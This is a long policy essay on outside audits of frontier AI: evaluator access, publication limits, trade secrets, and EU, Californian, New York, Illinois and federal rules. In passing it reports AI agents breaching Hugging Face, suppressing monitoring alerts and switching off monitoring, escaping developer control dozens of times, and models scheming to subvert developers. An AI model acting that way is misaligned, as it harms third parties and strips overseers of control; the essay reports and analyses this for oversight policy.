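Employees complained about confidentiality long before anyone proposed embedded evaluators. On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for what became known as a "right to warn". They wrote that companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' risks, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* recounts their argument that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it covers illegal conduct, and many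 of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and accepted that staff should use it before going public. They thought employees should remain free to tell the public until such a process existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. It also said confidentiality protects the technology from malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

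Some companies have since put protections in writing. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation for people who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also tells employees they have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, compared companies' policies and judged OpenAI's the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind. It found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish theirs. However, an embedded evaluator is a private organisation under contract to the company, so a right to report to a government agency does not obviously protect a conversation with the evaluator.

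The limits of these protections began to matter in practice in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were taking place when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

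Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's is about how the researchers handled confidential information and Balesni's is about what the company was doing with its promise at the time. All three former employees see the November programme as a retreat from that promise and think its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They know the company from the inside but also have a grievance against it.

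Mowshowitz doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage others. That seems likely even if OpenAI was right. A company must be able to act against real leaks, particularly when it is about to show outsiders its most sensitive systems. But an employee deciding how fully to answer an evaluator's question now knows that colleagues lost their jobs over something that happened in an outside safety collaboration, and may not know exactly what they did wrong. A written rule listing what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, and protecting anyone who follows it, would remove much of that uncertainty without burdening the company much.

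### What they may publish

The Hugging Face researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

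This arrangement protects readers against undisclosed omissions, but they still can't check a paraphrase against the original. Another developer trying to avoid the same failure would most want the missing context about training.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They write in a footnote that they knew the report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their substantive claims.

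The footnote is better evidence of pressure than a critic's suspicion, because the people under pressure wrote it. No contract term caused that pressure. METR had taken no fee, the researchers could disclose redactions, and OpenAI had been forthcoming. The researchers say they softened nothing they considered essential, but a reader cannot tell how the report would have differed if OpenAI had been required to give them access. The effect would probably be stronger for an evaluator that had fewer alternatives than METR or was less willing to acknowledge the pressure.

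Contracts can add to this pressure. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic told Reuters that not all of its discussions involved demands for significant control, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

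Anthropic's distinction places the tightest control on new evaluators. A new evaluator may misread an unfamiliar system, which is a good reason to let the company comment and to publish its reply beside the report, but it doesn't explain why the company should have to approve the text. If new evaluators must please a company before they gain full control of their reports, those who gain it will tend to be the ones the company found agreeable.

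Even a trusted evaluator may let a company edit its text. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement, so readers can discount the summary's wording.

The November agreements go further than these earlier arrangements in what they let evaluators disclose. Apollo Research and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and Apollo Research's terms forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency". They are probably the most valuable terms in these contracts, because an evaluator who can describe what is missing doesn't have to choose between publishing a misleading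 report and publishing none.

A dispute over a redaction still ends inside OpenAI. Transluce can take one to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and will receive the complete, unredacted report. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the organisation under assessment. If the committee rules against an evaluator, the evaluator can only tell the public about that outcome.

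OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is one of seven principles it issued for them in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit as soon as it is published. The argument is weaker for a finding about a company's conduct, such as a skipped test, because publishing it gives attackers little to use. A fixed maximum delay would allow time for repairs without letting a company postpone an awkward report until a new model has made it outdated.

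Apart from any delay or redaction, Transluce's contract lets it publish results only about released models, although it may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model, and the investigators published a long account of what it did. If Transluce found another internal model behaving the same way, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not Hugging Face or any other company whose systems the model might reach.

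## Trade secrets and what the law lets authorities see

Goyal and colleagues report that companies refusing to let auditors look inside their models usually cite privacy or trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from them. Recipes, customer lists and model weights can all qualify. The owner doesn't have to register a trade secret, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

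Unlike a trade secret, a patent gives an inventor a monopoly, usually for 20 years, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Google's founders built their search engine on PageRank, a method of ranking web pages by their links, which Stanford University patented. Since those patents expired in 2019, anyone has been free to use the method. Google keeps the rest of its ranking formula as a trade secret, which has no expiry date.

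AI developers have good reasons to prefer secrecy to patents and copyright. A patent on a training method would disclose the method to rivals, and the developer could hardly tell whether they were using it, because they train on private servers. Copyright may not cover model weights, since American law protects works of human authorship and no person writes the weights. Secrecy protects both the method and the weights without any filing, as long as customers can use the model only through the developer's servers.

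Trade-secret law also gives developers a reason to publish as little as possible. It forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it doesn't stop a rival from working out a secret independently or from the owner's publications. For example, two computer scientists rebuilt GPT-2's dataset from OpenAI's description of it without stealing a trade secret.

Nobody checks a trade-secret claim until somebody disputes it, so a company can apply the label to an embarrassing test result as easily as to a training method. But a secret keeps its protection when its owner shares it under a confidentiality agreement, as companies do with suppliers and prospective buyers. The law therefore gives a developer a strong reason not to publish its training data but a much weaker reason not to let an auditor search it.

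A government that publishes a company's trade secret may have to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data the company submitted knowing the agency might disclose it. Lawmakers can therefore demand a lot of information if they announce the terms in advance. xAI's challenge to California's training-data law will test how much they can demand, but most of the newer AI laws avoid the problem by letting companies redact what they publish.

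### Loomis and the secret sentencing score

Courts have already faced a similar dispute over COMPAS, the risk score described earlier. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also connected him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS, then called Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighed the factors behind the score. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation he wasn't allowed to see.

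In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that his risk score came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check their accuracy. It also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Every report must carry a written warning that the method is proprietary and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risks than it should.

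Checking the inputs helps, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The majority had denied Northpointe's request to file a brief.

Law professor Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers about him but couldn't show how much it had raised the score, because the weight given to that answer was secret.

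In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. Companies that sue each other routinely hand over secrets under protective orders, which limit who may see the material and let the judge punish leaks. She sees no reason to give defendants less access, particularly since they are not competitors. In 2015, however, a California appeals court let the maker of a DNA-analysis program withhold its source code from a man charged with murder. The company feared that a leak would ruin its business. That is a real risk, but companies already accept it in commercial lawsuits.

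Wexler's remedy resembles the confidential access that AI auditors now want. The main frontier AI laws adopt parts of it but differ considerably in who can see the secrets.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the most direct power to examine a model. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand the technical file that developers must keep, which covers the model's architecture, number of weights, training method and computing power. OpenAI left these details out of its GPT-4 report.

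If that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. For an evaluation, it may request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. For a language model, "other technical means" may matter more than source code because it seems broad enough to cover activations or fine-tuning, although the Act doesn't mention either.

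A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

Officials must keep what they learn confidential and protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary. The public sees little beyond the summary of training data.

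The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds testing by outsiders. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. Developers could often use the second exception while there are few qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

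### California, New York and Illinois

American states have relied more on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved.

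SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

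Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than removing information without notice, but no official routinely compares the redacted and unredacted versions.

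California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal requirements that give authorities information about unreleased models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not name the companies.

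The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalties also give developers an incentive to write vague frameworks rather than precise ones, because a developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the company has broken no law, which addresses one complaint in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

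But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists. So if the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed did share information in an outside collaboration, as the company claims, SB 53 would probably not have protected them.

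New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers must also register basic details, including whom the state should contact. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes.

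Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit examines whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor may need the test results to check that the company ran the tests it promised, but would need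 to run the model to check that those results are right.

The Illinois auditor will probably see more than the state does. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, sends the same redacted report to the state, and keeps the full report. An official who suspects a redaction hides a violation would therefore have to get the full report another way, such as through an investigation or a lawsuit.

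An audit can also be done correctly and still reveal little about safety. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each new model for hacking ability but sets a very high threshold for concern. If the company runs the test and applies the threshold, the auditor should report that it complied, because changing the threshold is not the auditor's job.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further. It would require published frameworks and annual compliance audits. It would also create independent verification organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

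Unlike compliance auditors, the verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is sensible but hard for an auditor to apply, because it means weighing everyday benefits to millions of people against a small chance of disaster that nobody knows how to estimate well. The verifiers would submit their assessments securely to the Under Secretary, so a federal official would see more than Illinois expects its own officials to see.

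A verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which being chosen by the company does not. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

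OpenAI has endorsed the proposal for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. One reason may be that the bill, as introduced, would have replaced the state laws with a single national standard. The bill also left out whistleblower protection that was in an earlier draft. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this odd, because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially but would not protect an employee fired for reporting one.

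On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stronger laws and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

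The table compares the four laws and the bill, as introduced.

| Law | What the public sees | What authorities see | What outside auditors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data | Technical files and, on request, the model | What the developer considers "appropriate", if it signed the Code |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No audit required |
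| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety disclosures | Incident reports and registration details | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Safety framework, model reports and audit report, with redactions | Incident reports and the redacted audit report | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports, risk reports and verifiers' assessments | Evidence for a yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier's assessment |

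### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in "White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs". Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

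The accord does not specify how the reviews should be done. A company could hire an auditor to read its policies for a week or let one fine-tune its unreleased models for a year, and claim either way that it kept its promise. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its agreements with four outside assessors, so the accord may have had some effect. But OpenAI and the assessors negotiated the terms of access themselves, and the accord gives an assessor no recourse when the company refuses a request.

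### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the reporting rules because nobody disputes that it was serious. Goyal and colleagues write that SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident kept the attack from triggering mandatory reporting.

The definition covers four kinds of event, including theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Those events count only if they result in death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law names autonomous cyberattacks as one of the dangers, but an attack below both thresholds falls outside this category.

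The last kind of event is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues may simplify the law slightly too much when they describe it as excluding behaviour during an evaluation. It excludes only behaviour during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well agents exploited software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. If the agents did deceive OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, OpenAI arguably had to report the incident. However, OpenAI would first decide for itself whether the definition applied, and its answer would be confidential.

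The Illinois and New York laws were not yet in force, but they would probably have given the same result. Illinois's definitions closely track those in the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but only for incidents its law covers.

The European rules are broader. They require developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, and the Code of Practice sets a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model ran most of the attacking agents, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone for a missed report until August.

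The FRONTIER Act would come closest to covering the breach. Its list of critical incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer might argue that it had not lost control of a test it could have stopped.

Even so, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell the public, since the reports go to officials. The public learned about the breach because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A 15-day deadline would not have sped up disclosure.

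Reporting rules would matter more for incidents that the victims don't notice, or that have no outside victim. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A law requiring such reports would let officials see a pattern before one of the agents attacked someone who could report the attack.

### Disclosure through the courts

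Lawsuits can force companies to disclose information that no AI law requires them to disclose. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Neither claim depends on whether the Hugging Face breach met SB 53's definition of a critical incident.

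According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not confirmed cyberattacks. The disclosure came after Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

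Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). But an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He added that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

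If the case continues, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The documents could include the Slack messages that OpenAI's embedded assessors are not allowed to read. A trade-secret claim would not normally block these requests. The judge would more likely issue a protective order like those Wexler recommends for criminal trials, so the state's lawyers and experts would see the documents but the public might not. Lawsuits do sometimes make such documents public. In 1998, settlements with American tobacco companies released millions of pages of internal documents, including research on the dangers of smoking that the companies had concealed.

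Litigation, though, is a slow way to oversee AI companies, and it comes after the harm. A settlement can end the case before outsiders see the evidence. The penalties California seeks, $2,500 per violation for each defendant, are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, although it could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter far more.

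After the breach, a coalition of 15 states also asked OpenAI for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter cannot compel a reply, but any of those attorneys general could follow it with a subpoena. Academic researchers and people harmed by a model have no such power unless they sue, and they usually can't sue without already knowing that something went wrong.

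## What the accountability and safety communities both demand, and where they differ

Few people outside an AI company can force it to open its records, so both communities have tried to persuade companies and lawmakers to allow audits. Both have also described in some detail what a good audit needs.

On the accountability side, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit schemes in other industries, from organic food labels to nursing homes, on five points: what the audit covers, how independent the auditors are, what they can see, what professional standards they meet, and what happens afterwards, including whether the public sees the results. It warns that an outside audit may work no better than a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences.

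On the safety side, Casper and colleagues cite these five points as general limitations of algorithm audits and devote their own paper to access. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, covers most of the other points.

| Subject | Raji and colleagues | Casper and colleagues and the AI Evaluator Forum | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A precise question, preferably tied to existing law, with public complaints helping to choose the target | Capabilities, risks, serious incidents, and the company's training and safety practices | Partial |
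| Independence | The company should neither choose nor directly pay the auditor | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings | Partial |
| Access | Whatever the question requires, through a controlled channel if necessary | Weights, gradients, fine-tuning and development records; the same access as highly privileged staff | Close |
| Professionalism | Training, common standards, accreditation, and a board that can discipline auditors | Deep technical expertise; conditions that somebody standardises and enforces | Partial |
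| Public disclosure | A register of all audit reports, at least in summary | Reports that state the access and methods used; public findings after time-limited redaction | Close |

The two communities agree most closely on access. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Auditors in all 13 schemes the paper examines could see confidential information, so it rejects trade secrets as a reason for refusing access. One of its examples is an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. The auditors reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. A safety researcher offered the same terms for a frontier model would also complain about the lack of access.

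Neither community has an established profession of auditors to rely on. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a trial in which training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. AI evaluators have less guidance than a health code provides. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

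### Why each side wants access

The accountability community mainly suspects companies of hiding what they do. Raji and colleagues say that researchers at Google lost their jobs and could not publish criticism of large language models. (Google has said that one of them, Timnit Gebru, resigned.) They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

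Safety researchers also worry about scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. A scheming model would hide its aims from the company too, so even an honest company could not tell the auditor about them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

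Full disclosure would therefore answer most of the accountability community's suspicion but not the safety community's worry. Safety researchers distrust companies as well, though. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute concerned with advanced AI, told Transformer that AI companies both do the homework and grade it. But a company can sympathise more easily with the worry about its models than with the suspicion of its own conduct. If its model is deceiving people, the company is being deceived too and may welcome help in finding out. It has less reason to welcome an investigation into whether it has deceived the public. The four organisations that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments all study how models behave.

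### How different reasons can support one rule

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended that the two communities cooperate through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement. In such an agreement, people who can't settle a theoretical dispute soon but face an urgent practical problem agree on what to do and leave the dispute unresolved. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, because the countries that adopted it in 1948 agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

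Suppose a law let auditors read the log of every training run. A lawyer might support the law because the log shows when managers learned of a fault, and a safety researcher might support it because the log shows how often training rewarded the model for cheating. Because both need the same log, neither has to persuade the other, and the company can't satisfy one while refusing the other.

The agreement comes under more strain when the law has to specify who may read the log. A safety researcher might accept that only a few cleared experts see it, while a lawyer acting for someone the model has harmed would want to see it herself. Stix and Maas acknowledge that this kind of agreement can break when a new question arises, because the parties never work out where it ends. They also acknowledge that it can cut short a debate that would have led both to a better policy.

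Both communities think the worst outcome is to agree only on vague principles. The phrase "responsible AI development" hides their differences and commits them to very little compared with a certification scheme that names its tests. "Independent" and "access" could easily become just as vague.

### Evidence that the communities have come together

The two communities quarrelled publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who replied within days that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg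 and Miller, 2025) treats support for the pause as common ground, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. But the letter and the reply both called for outside scrutiny. The letter called for independent experts to audit shared safety rules, and the reply called for laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model architectures.

The two fields also do much of their research apart. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (roughly the accountability community's field) from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each author with at least two papers as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If the safety and ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about half.

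The 83.1% figure appears to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the total. It is consistent with the published rates for the separate fields, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, if the calculation counts only authors who stuck to one field. A single keyword from the other list can make an author mixed, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also find that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because a few prolific authors are central to any such network. The study gives one measure of separation for the whole period, so it can't show whether the gap is closing.

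Open letters are better evidence about policy than co-authorship, because people can support the same rule without writing a paper together. The 2024 safe-harbour letter, which asked companies to protect independent testers, covered research on bias and copyright as well as misuse. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* names among its signatories Raji, Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The June 2024 letter from AI company employees, reprinted in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks.'*, lists deepening inequality, misinformation and loss of control among the risks of AI.

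In October 2024 researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop on outside evaluation with Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's organisation. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, many speakers agreed on the need for legal protection and common standards.

The evaluators' 2026 letter has the widest mix of signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum lists Buolamwini, Chowdhury and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton critic of exaggerated claims about AI. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence in its conduct. Stephen Casper also signed, as did Daniel Ho, one of Raji's co-authors.

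Signing takes little effort, and these people signed in a personal capacity. Still, prominent members of both communities were willing to back the same fairly specific request, which was not true of the pause letter.

### Public reports or vetted auditors

The best argument for letting the public see more is that vetted experts miss things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software for years, through an interface that let companies keep their models secret. Raji and colleagues recount that NIST, despite its access and expertise, did not measure differences between demographic groups until after outside researchers Buolamwini and Gebru published their small black-box study. It had missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

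Companies can also obstruct outsiders who have no official status. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened a German research group with legal action.

The best argument for vetted auditors is that they can see far more than any company would publish, because some findings are dangerous to publish and some records contain other people's secrets.

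Raji and colleagues accept much of this second argument. They would let regulators vet auditors and control their access, and would allow public summaries in place of full reports. They also describe a compromise from accounting, where the board that inspects American audit firms doesn't publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which rewards repairs. That would be too long for frontier AI, because a developer often replaces its best model within a year, but a shorter period could work in the same way.

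The two communities still disagree about who can qualify. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics tend to choose new questions over ones that matter to the people affected. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for organisations with "deep relevant technical expertise", which might exclude a tenants' association. The two approaches could be combined, since law firms can hire technical experts, as they already do for patent trials. The letter also supports greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, and describes embedded evaluation as an addition to both.

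### Open weights or secure ones

The strongest argument for open weights is that no company can stop the research, edit the results or close the researcher's account. But releasing weights is permanent and lets anyone remove the model's refusals, which is the argument for keeping them secure.

The two communities don't divide neatly over whether to release model weights. Safety researchers use open models for much of their work, and the accountability community studies harms caused by removing safeguards, such as when people adapt open image generators to make sexual images of someone without consent. Stella Biderman, whose organisation EleutherAI publishes open models, signed the evaluators' letter alongside Hinton, who opposes releasing the weights of the largest models.

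Both communities could sign on to the AI Evaluator Forum's request because it asks for access inside companies and takes no position on releasing model weights. The dispute over releasing weights matters more for research that no company would allow on its own servers, such as a study that might support a lawsuit against it.

### Present harms or catastrophic ones

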